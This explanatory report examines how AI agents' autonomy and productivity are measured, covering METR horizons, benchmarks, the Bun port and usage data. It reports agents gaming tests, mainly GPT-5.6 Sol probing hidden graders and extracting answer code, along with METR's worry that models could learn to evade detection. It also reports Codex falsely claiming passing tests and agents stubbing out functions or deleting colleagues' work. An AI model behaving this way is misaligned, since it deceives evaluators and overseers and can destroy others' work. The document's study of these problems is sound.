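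METR has since moved toward fewer and harder tasks. Its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 used five tasks, including a constrained version of a contest in training a small language model quickly and a test of judging conceptual arguments (METR, 2026). Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary of the results. METR published a broader update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

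The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America, some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. For a supervisor, a horizon measured on work that a program can check is therefore a poor guide to how long an agent can be left alone with work that needs judgement.

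### When the agent cheats

When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested on its standard harness. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies the task disallows, to get a better score. On one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the tests METR would use to grade it. On another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

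An evaluator could score a run like this as a failure, score it as a success or leave it out. Sol's 50% horizon ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR treated the cheating, The Decoder reports. If horizons double every four months, that 24-fold difference equals about a year and a half of progress. METR considered none of the figures reliable.

Even 11.3 hours isn't a safe lower limit, because any run in which the model cheated without METR noticing still counted as a success. The figure could also be too low, because the model might have honestly solved some of the tasks on which it was caught cheating if it had found no shortcut. METR adds that prompt wording can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the post, and they did so despite the unflattering result.

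METR found it somewhat reassuring that the cheating was so obvious, since this suggested that people would notice worse behaviour too. It said it might worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to evade detection. On this reasoning, a drop in the measured cheating rate could mean that a model cheats less or that it hides its cheating better. Evaluators can't tell which from the final score, so they need some other way to find out.

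### What different graders can see

An outcome grader checks only the end result. Suppose the agent that converts a company's reporting scripts has to reproduce last year's reports. The grader runs the new scripts and compares their output with the old reports. The agent would get full marks if it stored copies of the old reports and wrote scripts to print them.

Hidden tests make this harder. The grader could run the scripts on a month of data the agent never saw, and the stored copies would fail. But hidden tests work only while they stay hidden, and Sol found ways to get information about them through its submissions.

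A trajectory grader reads the actions the agent took. It could detect the agent copying the old reports. It could also detect that an agent whose scripts work perfectly opened the payroll database without permission, which neither of the other methods would reveal. Unlike a trajectory monitor, it usually works after the run has ended.

A trajectory may contain hundreds of actions, so evaluators often use a second model to read it. That model can miss a violation or flag a legitimate but unusual method as one. A grader that requires a particular sequence of steps will also mark down an agent that finds a better one. It is usually safer to let the agent choose its own method and check the trajectory for a short list of forbidden actions.

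An agent's own tests are no substitute for hidden ones. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) tested coding agents on small programming projects with a one-page file of rules. In 11 of its 36 steps with the rules file, OpenAI's Codex reported that the task was complete and all tests passed, but its code passed fewer than half of Dhuri's hidden tests. Codex's own tests had passed. One rule called for idempotency keys, which are labels that let a server recognise a repeated request, but another said to do exactly what the task asked, and the tasks had not asked for the keys. Codex added them, and its tests checked the program against the same reading of the rules.

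The 11 steps came from only four projects, and later steps repeated the first mistake, so they are closer to four independent cases than to 11. The hidden tests also reflect Dhuri's own reading of two conflicting rules. Even so, the case is relevant to the runs at Monks, where agents checked one another's code. If all the agents misread a requirement in the same way, the code could pass every test and review.

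### One success in eight or eight in eight

Pass@k and pass^k measure very different things about an agent that attempts a task k times. Pass@k is the chance that at least one attempt succeeds, while pass^k is the chance that all of them do. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k is p^k. The table shows both for eight attempts.

| Chance of success per attempt | At least one success in eight | Eight successes in eight |
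|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.6% | 0.4% |
| 90% | over 99.99% | 43% |
| 99% | over 99.99% | 92% |

The right measure depends on whether failures can be discarded. If a company wants a faster version of one program and can easily test every candidate, it needs only one success in eight attempts and can throw the other seven away. If an agent updates customer accounts every night, each failure may reach a customer. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time will probably fail at least once in eight nights. To have a 90% chance of succeeding eight nights in a row, it must succeed 98.7% of the time.

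Real attempts are not independent, which brings the two measures closer together. METR gives the example of GPT-5 on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on the mixed third, its overall success rate is 50%. Its chance of at least one success in eight attempts is then 67%, and its chance of eight successes is 33%. If the attempts were independent, those chances would be 99.6% and 0.4%.

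So a 50% horizon describes the agent's average success on tasks of that length, not its chance of success on each one. The agent can do many of these tasks reliably, and a user who knows which ones can hand them over. If a job recurs, the user can learn more from a few trial runs than from the average, although ruling out rare failures takes many more runs, as a later section explains. For a job the agent will do only once, the user has only the average to go on.

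METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

### Long tasks with partial credit

Other benchmarks break a long task into parts, which shows how far an agent got before it failed. *RoadmapBench* (Xu, Yang et al., 2026) contains 115 tasks based on real upgrades to 17 open-source software projects in five programming languages. The agent receives the older version of a project and a list of functions that the next version introduced, typically five. The list describes how each function should behave but not how to build it, and each function has its own tests. The median real upgrade changed about 3,700 lines of code across 51 files, and the agent has two hours of wall-clock time. *RoadmapBench* removes later versions from the project's history so that the agent cannot look up the answer.

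Each model has two results. The resolved rate is the share of tasks in which every part passed, and the completion score gives credit for each part according to its weight. The last column of the table, calculated from these two, shows how much of a task the agent completed on average when it failed to finish.

| Model | Resolved rate | Completion score | Average completion of unfinished tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
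| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.1% | 69.2% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 32.2% | 62.7% | 45% |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.6% | 49.7% | 29% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 18.3% | 48.6% | 37% |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | 5.2% | 17.7% | 13% |

GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4 Pro have nearly the same completion score, but GPT-5.4 finished many more tasks, so someone who wants a job done overnight would choose it. The choice might matter little to someone who plans to take over in the morning, provided the finished parts are sound and easy to tell from the unfinished ones.

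Claude Opus 4.7's successes and failures also clustered by task. If it had passed each of a task's five equally weighted parts independently 69.2% of the time, it would have finished 16% of the tasks, but it finished 39%. METR found the same pattern across repeated attempts.

Xu and colleagues also ran several models in a second harness. Claude Opus 4.7 finished almost the same share of tasks (38.3%) with an average of 59 turns instead of 140, so the number of turns is a poor measure of how much work an agent did. DeepSeek V4 Pro's share fell from 18.3% to 10.4%, so its result depended heavily on the harness.

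These figures all come from a single attempt per task, so they can't show how often an agent would succeed twice on the same task. The gap between the two Claude models is only eight tasks. Xu and colleagues kept a task only if stronger and weaker models got distinguishable scores on it. This makes the benchmark good at ranking models, but it also means that 39.1% isn't an estimate of the share of software upgrades Claude Opus 4.7 could complete in general.

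### When the grader is wrong

The models that struggle with RoadmapBench score over 80% on SWE-bench Verified, an older set of 500 problems from Python projects. Part of the difference is size, since a typical SWE-bench Verified solution changes about 33 lines. Faulty tests also affect the older scores. In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 of the problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of these, about 82 problems or 16% of the whole set, had tests that rejected correct solutions.

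The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. An agent could therefore lose marks when a faulty test rejected its correct solution, or gain them by remembering the answer. These errors push the score in opposite directions, but they may not cancel out, and OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. When models already score above 80% and the tests for one problem in six are faulty, a gain of two or three points may be due more to flaws in the tests than to better models.

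Xu and colleagues tried to catch such faults before publishing. They had agents of three ability levels attempt each task, classified each failure as a fault in the task or in the agent's work, repaired the faulty tasks and repeated the process. This should catch tests that reject good work, but it is less suited to finding tests that accept bad work, because it examines only failures. METR found that agents performed substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it by algorithm, so work that passed the tests was often worse than its score suggested.

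### From the test to the job

Agents' horizons are much shorter on real work than on benchmarks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often agents complete its researchers' tasks on their own. Between March and October 2026, the rate rose from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Together with the 46% mentioned earlier for two-to-four-hour tasks, this suggests the 50% horizon on this work was no more than about three hours. Success also varied by type of work, with agents completing 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

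The gap is larger at 80% success. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates the 80% horizon on real tasks at about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after raising OpenAI's figure to account for ambiguous or impossible requests. The benchmark horizons he uses for comparison, extrapolated from a general index of AI capability, are 41 and 33 times as long.

Some of that gap comes from whose time is counted. Naam acknowledges that an expert in a field may work up to ten times as fast as the skilled newcomers METR times. If the companies' figures are closer to expert time, this could account for as much as a factor of ten, leaving a three- or fourfold gap. The extrapolated horizons are also less certain than measured ones. But even the smaller gap matters to someone scheduling checks, because the 80% horizon on their own work could be two hours when the benchmark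 suggests eight.

Benchmarks also leave out most of what users say to an agent. Slinko, Golubev and Titov (2026), in *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows*, studied 4,782 sessions in programming software made by their employer, JetBrains. A third of the sessions had at least three messages from the user. In these longer sessions, users often switched between kinds of request, for instance from a new feature to a question about existing code and then to a review. New features and bug fixes made up less than half of the messages, but they make up 94% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench in which each task arrives as one complete message.

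Slinko and colleagues then took 700 SWE-Bench Pro tasks and split each into three messages, so the agent learned the requirements gradually. Across four models, with three runs of each condition, costs roughly doubled but success rates didn't change consistently. That is mildly reassuring for users who explain a job bit by bit. But the researchers did no significance tests, and they fixed the messages in advance, so the simulated user never reacted to the agent's work. The messages also had to keep every original requirement and add no new ones. The experiment therefore doesn't show what happens when a user changes their mind three hours into a job and the agent has to work out what to undo.

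Mistakes also do less harm in a test than at work. In a list that Witkin quotes, METR says that very few of its tasks penalize mistakes, few require careful use of a limited resource, and none involve other autonomous agents. An agent can try a risky command, see it fail and try something else without lowering its score. An agent that did this in a company's live system could delete data on the first attempt, so a long horizon may partly reflect persistence that would be dangerous outside the sandbox.

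A test can also miss harmful behaviour that has no effect on the score. METR's definition of cheating covers ways of getting a better result, so it leaves out this behaviour. An agent that solves the task honestly but also deletes a neighbouring folder gets full marks unless the test includes such a folder and checks it afterwards. Many overeager actions are like this. For example, the agent that removed branches from a shared server would have passed a test that checked only whether the old branches were gone.

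## Studies of what autonomy adds to output

A benchmark shows which tasks an agent can finish, but a company that pays for agents wants to know how much more useful software it gets. The evidence of that gain ranges from accounts of single projects to the records of more than 100,000 developers.

### Porting Bun in 11 days

Bun, a program that runs and packages JavaScript code, has over 22 million downloads a month. In May 2026 its creator, Sumner, used agents to translate it from the programming language Zig to another language, Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that the agents converted 535,496 lines in 11 days. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, and Sumner used a pre-release version of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5, so the account comes from an employee of the company that sells the agent.

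In Zig, programmers free memory by hand, and mistakes in doing so had caused many of Bun's crashes and leaks. Rust's compiler rejects much of the code with such mistakes.

Sumner first spent about three hours with Claude working out how each Zig pattern should look in Rust. He tried the method on three files before applying it to all 1,448. He then ran about 50 workflows, each a loop that gave agents one kind of job, such as translating files or fixing compiler errors. At the peak, 64 agents worked at once. In a typical loop, one agent wrote the code, two others looked for faults and a fourth applied the corrections. The reviewing agents saw only the change, without the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume it was wrong. In one case they caught code that compiled but would have freed the same memory twice.

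The main check was Bun's own test suite, which is written in TypeScript and so could run against both the Zig and Rust versions. On Linux, the suite had 60,624 tests containing about 1.4 million separate checks. Sumner merged the new code once every test passed on all platforms and he had verified that the tests were really running. He also read a lot of the code, but he could not have read all of it. The change added about a million lines, which would take 2,000 hours to read at 500 lines an hour, or roughly a working year.

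The agents wrote all the code, but Sumner supervised them closely. About two minutes into the full translation, agents sharing a folder began running commands that hid or discarded one another's unfinished work, and he had to forbid those commands. When he asked for code that compiled, agents replaced the failing functions with empty stand-ins. The stress tests used up the machine's disk space and crashed it several times, even after he set hard limits on memory and processor use. He monitored the workflows for most of the 11 days, and when he found a fault, he changed the loop's instructions instead of correcting the code by hand.

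Sumner counts 19 known regressions, all since fixed, in which something that worked in the old version broke in the new one. In one, an agent had left a temporary value of 64 where the original had 2,048, which cut the number of file names Bun could hold from 8.4 million to about 270,000. Real projects hit that limit, although the test suite never had. The new version also fixes 128 bugs that were in the last Zig release. Claude Code has run on the Rust version since June. Willison (2026) confirmed this independently by finding the names of 563 Rust source files inside the installed program.

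The port cost around $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, not counting Sumner's time or the work after the merge. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year, which would have cost $300,000 even at $100,000 each. But he also says the team would never have spent that year on a port and would have kept fixing bugs one at a time. The gain is therefore the value of a port that wouldn't otherwise exist, which is harder to estimate than the cost of three engineers.

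Few projects suit agents this well. The old program defined exactly what the new one should do, and the tests could check the result without a person reading it. The work divided into more than a thousand files, so by METR's definition of a long task, much of the port counts as many shorter tasks. Sumner had written the original, so he knew what to look for. A company that asked agents to design a new product would have few of these advantages.

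### METR's randomised trials

Unlike a single project, METR's 2025 trial had a comparison group. Experienced open-source developers listed tasks on their own projects, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The data came from February to June 2025, so the result is now mainly of historical interest.

A follow-up by METR (2026) began in August 2025 and covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took 18% less time for the ten developers who returned from the first trial (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less time for the 47 new developers (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference for either group.

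METR considers the new data unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed had not submitted tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI.

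The choice of which tasks to submit can greatly change a trial's result. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI, and AI saves 5% of the time on seven of them and 80% on the other three. The trial will measure an average saving of 27.5% if the developer submits all ten, but only 5% if the developer holds back the three on which AI helps most.

METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger than its estimates, but says its data are only very weak evidence of how much larger. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), a re-analysis, examined how much the overall estimate of about 6% could rise after accounting for the missing tasks and developers. The estimate rose to 20% under assumptions deliberately chosen to make it high.

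Agents that work alone also make time hard to measure. Some developers worked on something else while an agent ran, and had trouble reporting how long the first task had taken. If an agent spends three hours on a bug while its user spends 20 minutes describing the problem and checking the fix, either figure could count as the time taken. In a May 2026 survey, METR asked separately about increases in speed and in the value of what people produced. METR calls surveys "flawed but useful", since respondents struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately.

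### A company that doubled its pull requests

Studies based on records of ordinary work don't have to persuade people to give up AI, but they lack random assignment. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a mid-sized software company through a drive to use more AI. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase.

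Some of that increase would have happened anyway. He and colleagues therefore compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and adjusted for the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. If a new user's output rose by 50% while the coworkers' rose by 20%, the researchers would attribute a 25% increase to AI (1.5 ÷ 1.2 = 1.25). Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46 at the level of use in April 2026. Starting to use AI raised output by about 12%, and the rest of the increase came as developers used it more.

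The size of the effect is uncertain. Two alternative methods, which compared new users only with people who hadn't yet started, gave average effects of 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the usual 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate a gain that grows with use. The company was also a favourable setting for AI because it didn't limit spending on tools. When developers started using AI, output rose by 44% in code repositories created since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, though the smaller increase could have been chance. That fits METR's early finding of a slowdown among developers working on mature projects.

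The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so engineers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The cost of the tools grew much faster than output. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer. By April, this came to about $19 per pull request, which is cheap compared with an engineer's time but about twelve times the July figure.

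### From code written to software used

A pull request can be merged without leading to a product that anyone uses. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured how much of the gain from AI tools remains at each stage from writing code to shipping it. They used public records from the code-hosting site GitHub and Microsoft's data on AI use, with a sample of more than 100,000 developers. They matched each person who adopted a tool with someone who had been similarly active in the same calendar week a year earlier, because a match from the same year might have been using AI privately.

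The paper covers three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that a developer supervises as they work, and agents that work on a task independently and then submit a pull request. The table gives the estimated effect of adopting all three.

| Stage of production | Output relative to no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
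| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinkage with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before with human effort. If the incoming work is multiplied by A and the human effort stays the same, output is multiplied by

G = (θA^ρ + 1 − θ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ measures how strongly output depends on the incoming work, and σ measures how easily that work can substitute for human effort. The researchers estimate σ at 0.25, which makes ρ −3 and means substitution is difficult. If θ is 0.5, as an illustration, doubling the amount of code raises output by 21% at the next stage and by about 9% at the stage after that. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise output at the next stage by only 26%, because people still have to review the code and decide what to release.

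The model leaves out some ways around the problem. It holds human effort fixed at each later stage, although a developer who writes less code could spend the time on review. It also treats unreviewed AI work as worthless, but companies do ship it.

The gain is smaller still when measured by how much people use the software. Since mid-2025, the number of new apps has risen on the Apple App Store, Google Play and the Chrome Web Store, but has changed little on SourceForge. Total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise on any of the four marketplaces. A September 2026 article by MIT Sloan summarised this as more releases with no matching rise in downloads or user reviews. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them, but the data can't distinguish between these explanations.

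App marketplaces also don't include software that companies build for themselves, which accounted for most of the long runs at Monks. A count of releases doesn't measure their size, so the first Rust version of Bun will count the same as a version that corrects a spelling mistake.

### Human review as the bottleneck

At the company that doubled its pull requests per developer, the number of developers also grew, so total pull requests rose 3.1-fold. The number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, leaving each with about twice as many pull requests to review.

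The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. Because the total number of pull requests had also tripled, the number that no person reviewed grew roughly ninefold.

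In the company's records, the share of pull requests that were merged fell from 91% to 85%, and the share that reversed an earlier change stayed about the same. These figures are weak evidence that quality held up, because a more lenient review process would merge more bad code, and faulty code is reversed only if someone notices the fault. He and colleagues say their measures miss defects, service failures and code that will be hard to maintain, and they claim only to have found no sudden drop in quality.

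AI-assisted work gets little review in open-source projects too. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of the merged pull requests people had made with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. Contributors with little previous involvement in a project got their AI-assisted work approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than its core members did. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), an analysis of 224 organisations, found that human comments per thousand lines fell for all kinds of pull request, including those with no trace of AI. Reviewers may have had less attention left for code written without AI, although some of the pull requests with no trace of AI probably involved it.

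The effect on waiting times is less consistent. At the company He and colleagues studied, AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merge than others of the same size by the same author. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found the opposite in open source, where agents' pull requests merged slightly faster on average than people's. It suggests that agents may have been given smaller and better-defined jobs. Such jobs would be easier to check and so spend less time waiting for a reviewer.

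If a team can't review work as fast as its agents produce it, running them overnight adds less than the extra hours would otherwise allow. Suppose a team can properly review 20 pull requests a day and its agents already produce 20. Running the agents all night might double that to 40, but the team would have to leave 20 waiting or approve them with less care. The Bun port avoided this limit because the test suite did most of the checking.

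### When an agent can't test its answer

Research has no equivalent of Bun's test suite. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when a model for tabular data receives data unlike its training data. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would.

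The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days and $3,000 of model use for each question. They read the literature, repaired crashing servers and ran hundreds of experiments. The researchers patched a fault in the harness, but the agents did all the other engineering without help. Most of the collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors. Yet both papers were clear rejections, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

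The agents started with ideas similar to the original authors' but dropped them after small, weak tests. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent. Like the agents on the Bun port, they had AI reviewers, and one reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. The agents mostly responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, and continued with the same study.

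On Bun, a reviewer could point to a faulty line and the tests could confirm the repair. When the criticism was of a study's design, the agents had to decide whether to start again, and nothing in their environment let them check whether they had decided well. An extra 24 hours didn't change the outcome. These runs might have gone better if a researcher had interrupted, for example to ask on the second day whether the datasets were large enough to support the conclusion.

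Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the work they were grading, and they had spent months on their own answers to the same questions. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness, most of the same failures appeared, so the choice of model and harness probably doesn't explain them. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models, which may do better.

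### Anthropic's 25% figure

None of these studies isolates what happens when people stop approving each action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that auto mode users on its Team and Enterprise plans "ship about 25% more PRs". In auto mode, a second model approves or blocks each action. The difference may not be due to auto mode, because Anthropic doesn't say whom it compared these users with, over what period, or whether it adjusted for differences between the groups.

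Anthropic published the figure on August 7, a week before auto mode became the default on some plans. Until then, users or their employers had to choose it. Anthropic reports that the healthcare company Garner Health made it the default for all 550 employees. Elsewhere, the people most likely to turn it on were probably those who already gave agents a lot of work. Similarly, a study by He and colleagues found that early users of AI tools were far more productive than their coworkers even before adopting the tools.

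That alone could produce the whole 25%. Suppose half of a company's engineers use agents heavily and each open 25 pull requests a month, while the other half each open 20. If the heavy users all switch to auto mode and it has no effect, they will still open 25% more pull requests than everyone else.

The figure could also be roughly right. If handling permission prompts takes up a fraction w of a developer's working time, removing them multiplies output by 1/(1 − w). A 25% gain would require w to be 20%, or one day in a five-day week. That seems like a lot of time to spend on approvals, but fewer prompts also let people run several agents at once or leave one running overnight. In *Running auto mode in production*, an Anthropic article about its customers, Vorwerck (2026) quotes an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, who started an agent at 10 pm. It worked until 5 am and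 had three pull requests ready in the morning. Vorwerck also reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. If so, the ninefold increase in uninterrupted time was accompanied by a much smaller change in pull requests.

Pull requests are a poor unit for this comparison. One can be a one-word correction or a million-line change, like Sumner's to Bun. The number of pull requests also doesn't show whether anyone read the code carefully or whether customers use the result. Demirer and colleagues estimate that supervised agents raised pull requests by 65% but releases by only 20%. If the gain from auto mode shrank in the same proportion, 25% more pull requests would mean about 8% more releases.

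### Better models or fewer interruptions

A company deciding how closely to supervise its agents has reason to care why output rose. It could keep its approval prompts and still get most of the benefit if the gain came from better models, but each prompt would reduce output if the gain came from agents stopping less often. Both changes happened over the same two years, and the available studies mostly measure their combined effect.

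| Source | What it compares | Why it can't isolate fewer interruptions |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Tasks with and without AI, assigned at random | Did not assign levels of supervision |
| He and colleagues | Developers before and after they started using AI | Models, amount of use and review all changed together |
| Demirer and colleagues | Three generations of tools | Newer tools came with newer models, and developers chose when to adopt |
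| Kirgis and colleagues | Two agents working alone on research | No closely supervised group |
| Anthropic | Auto mode users and an unstated comparison group | Users or employers chose the mode |

Demirer and colleagues come closest to measuring what autonomy adds, because they distinguish supervised agents from those that work alone. Developers who had adopted autocomplete and supervised agents made 2.4 times as many commits as they would have without AI. Adding autonomous agents raised this to 2.8 times, about 17% more. But the effects also followed the timing of major model launches, so better models may account for some of that 17%.

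He and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of better models directly. They looked for a jump in output after each of three model releases and, for comparison, in August 2025, when no new model came out. The August date seemed to have as large an effect as the real releases. AI use was rising steeply throughout the company, so any date during the rise would look like a turning point.

An experiment could measure what autonomy adds to output by randomly assigning developers to approve each action or to use auto mode, with the same model in both groups. Repeating it with an older model would show whether interruptions reduce output more when the model is better. The researchers would need to track which work was released and what faults appeared later, because counting only pull requests would favor developers who skip review.

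Anthropic may already have the data for a cheaper study. On August 14 it made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Team plan, while Enterprise customers still had to opt in. Comparing how output changed in the two groups would remove much of the self-selection, provided the Team group included everyone affected by the new default, even those who switched it off. Because the groups differ in other ways, their output would also need to have followed similar trends before the change. Anthropic planned to extend the default to Enterprise customers within about a month, which leaves only a few weeks to compare.

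## Usage records of how much freedom people give agents

Usage records show how long people let agents work and what checks they place on them. Anthropic used two sets of records for its February 2026 study of autonomy.

One set of records came from Claude Code, where Anthropic can follow whole sessions, but only in a single product that people use mainly for programming. The other was a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from Anthropic's public API, which other companies use to build Claude into their own products. The sample covers thousands of customers, but Anthropic can't link separate calls into runs, so it had to assess each call by itself, using the instructions and conversation that came with it.

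Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the data, so Claude estimated how complex each task was, how risky each action was and whether a person was involved. In Anthropic's checks, Claude was nearly always right when it found no person involved, but it sometimes reported involvement where there was none, which could happen when the agent was only moderating a message a user had written. Anthropic therefore treats its figures for human involvement as upper limits. The figures could still leave out some oversight, because a customer's staff may review the agent's work later, and the data wouldn't include that review.

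### How long agents work at a stretch

The median turn in Claude Code, from when the agent starts work until it stops, lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January, then declined somewhat from mid-January.

Anthropic suggests that new users may explain part of the decline, since the number of users doubled between January and mid-February. If the new users produced as many turns as the existing users, but no very long ones, the longest 0.1% of all turns would be the longest 0.2% of the existing users' turns. The 99.9th percentile would fall even if nobody had changed how they worked.

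Two other groups have measured turns in Claude Code. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions with various coding agents, collected from open-source developers who agreed to publish their logs. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* uses records from companies.

| Source | Median turn | 99.9th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 45 seconds | over 45 minutes at its peak |
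| Baumann and colleagues | 20 seconds | 55 minutes |
| Jellyfish Research | 1 minute | 94 minutes |

Some of the longest turns are mostly waiting. Jellyfish Research found one agent that ran for over three hours because it was waiting for an automated build and test process to finish. Another ran a scheduled check every ten minutes and produced nothing. Jellyfish also reports low human supervision in 83% of the longest turns, compared with 9% of turns in the shortest 90%. But it defines a turn as the stretch between two human inputs, so a long turn has little human involvement almost by definition.

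*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) uses OpenAI's records to add up the time each user's Codex agents worked in a day. On June 11, the median OpenAI employee who used Codex had 2.5 hours of agent work. Employees at the 99th percentile recently averaged about 71 hours a day, equivalent to about three agents working around the clock. During one week in June, 28.6% of Codex users at OpenAI had five or more agents running at once at some point, while about two-thirds of users outside the company never had two running at once. A person supervising five agents can give each one at most 12 minutes of attention an hour, on average.

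Anthropic's figures for Claude Code and OpenAI's runtime figures cover only interactive use, so they probably leave out scheduled runs like Holloran's. The most autonomous runs may therefore be missing from the records.

### Whether use lags behind capability

Anthropic concluded that there was a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than people gave them. Part of its case is that the longest turns grew steadily. If better models were the only cause, the length should have jumped with each release. The steady growth is reasonable evidence that something else mattered too, such as users' growing trust, but it doesn't show that the agents would have done good work with more freedom.

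Anthropic's records of its own staff are more relevant because they include results. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But Anthropic also released better models during those months, and Claude itself judged how hard the tasks were and whether they succeeded. The staff may have given Claude more freedom only as fast as it improved, which would leave no overhang.

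Anthropic also compared the longest turns, which lasted about 42 minutes, with METR's time horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, though it warned that the two aren't directly comparable. METR measures tasks by how long they take humans, while turn length measures how long the agent works. At the speed of the agent that converted the reporting scripts, a five-hour human task would take about 42 minutes, so this difference in measurement could explain the whole gap. The five-hour figure also assumes a 50% success rate, which is too low for many jobs that people would leave unsupervised.

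Many turns are short because the request is small. The most common kind of request that Baumann and colleagues identified was for help understanding existing code. An agent that answers such a question in 20 seconds doesn't need more freedom to do the task.

Johnston and colleagues give the overhang claim some support by comparing OpenAI's employees with outside users. If capability were the only limit, they argue, people with access to the same model should use it in similar ways. OpenAI's employees delegate far more, but they also have no usage limits and plenty of training, and much of their work is close to the systems OpenAI builds. Outside users may hold back because of cost or unfamiliarity, or because mistakes would hurt them more.

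Delegation was also growing outside OpenAI. In December 2025, 2.1% of individual Codex users sent at least one request that would have taken an experienced person eight hours or more. By May 2026 the share was 25.6%. A model estimated these times from the text of the requests, so the figures measure how much work people asked for, not how much the agents finished.

Results from open-source projects are a reason for caution about giving agents more freedom. In 41% of the sessions that Baumann and colleagues studied, the agent wrote more than 99% of the code that developers kept. A security scanner found 0.47 new flaws per 1,000 lines of this code, about three times the rate in code that people and agents wrote together. Delegation may not be the cause, because people may delegate different kinds of projects from those they work on with agents, and scanners raise false alarms. But the difference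 shows why longer runs alone are poor evidence that an agent can handle more autonomy.

### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

As people used Claude Code more, they more often let it act without approving each action, but they also interrupted it more often. Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let every action run without approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Users with around ten sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, compared with about 9% for more experienced users.

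Both changes make sense if users are moving from one method of supervision to another. Users who approve every action can refuse a bad one before it runs, so they have little reason to interrupt. Once they turn off approval prompts, they can stop a bad action only by interrupting. Anthropic takes the rise in interruptions as a sign that experienced users are still monitoring the agent.

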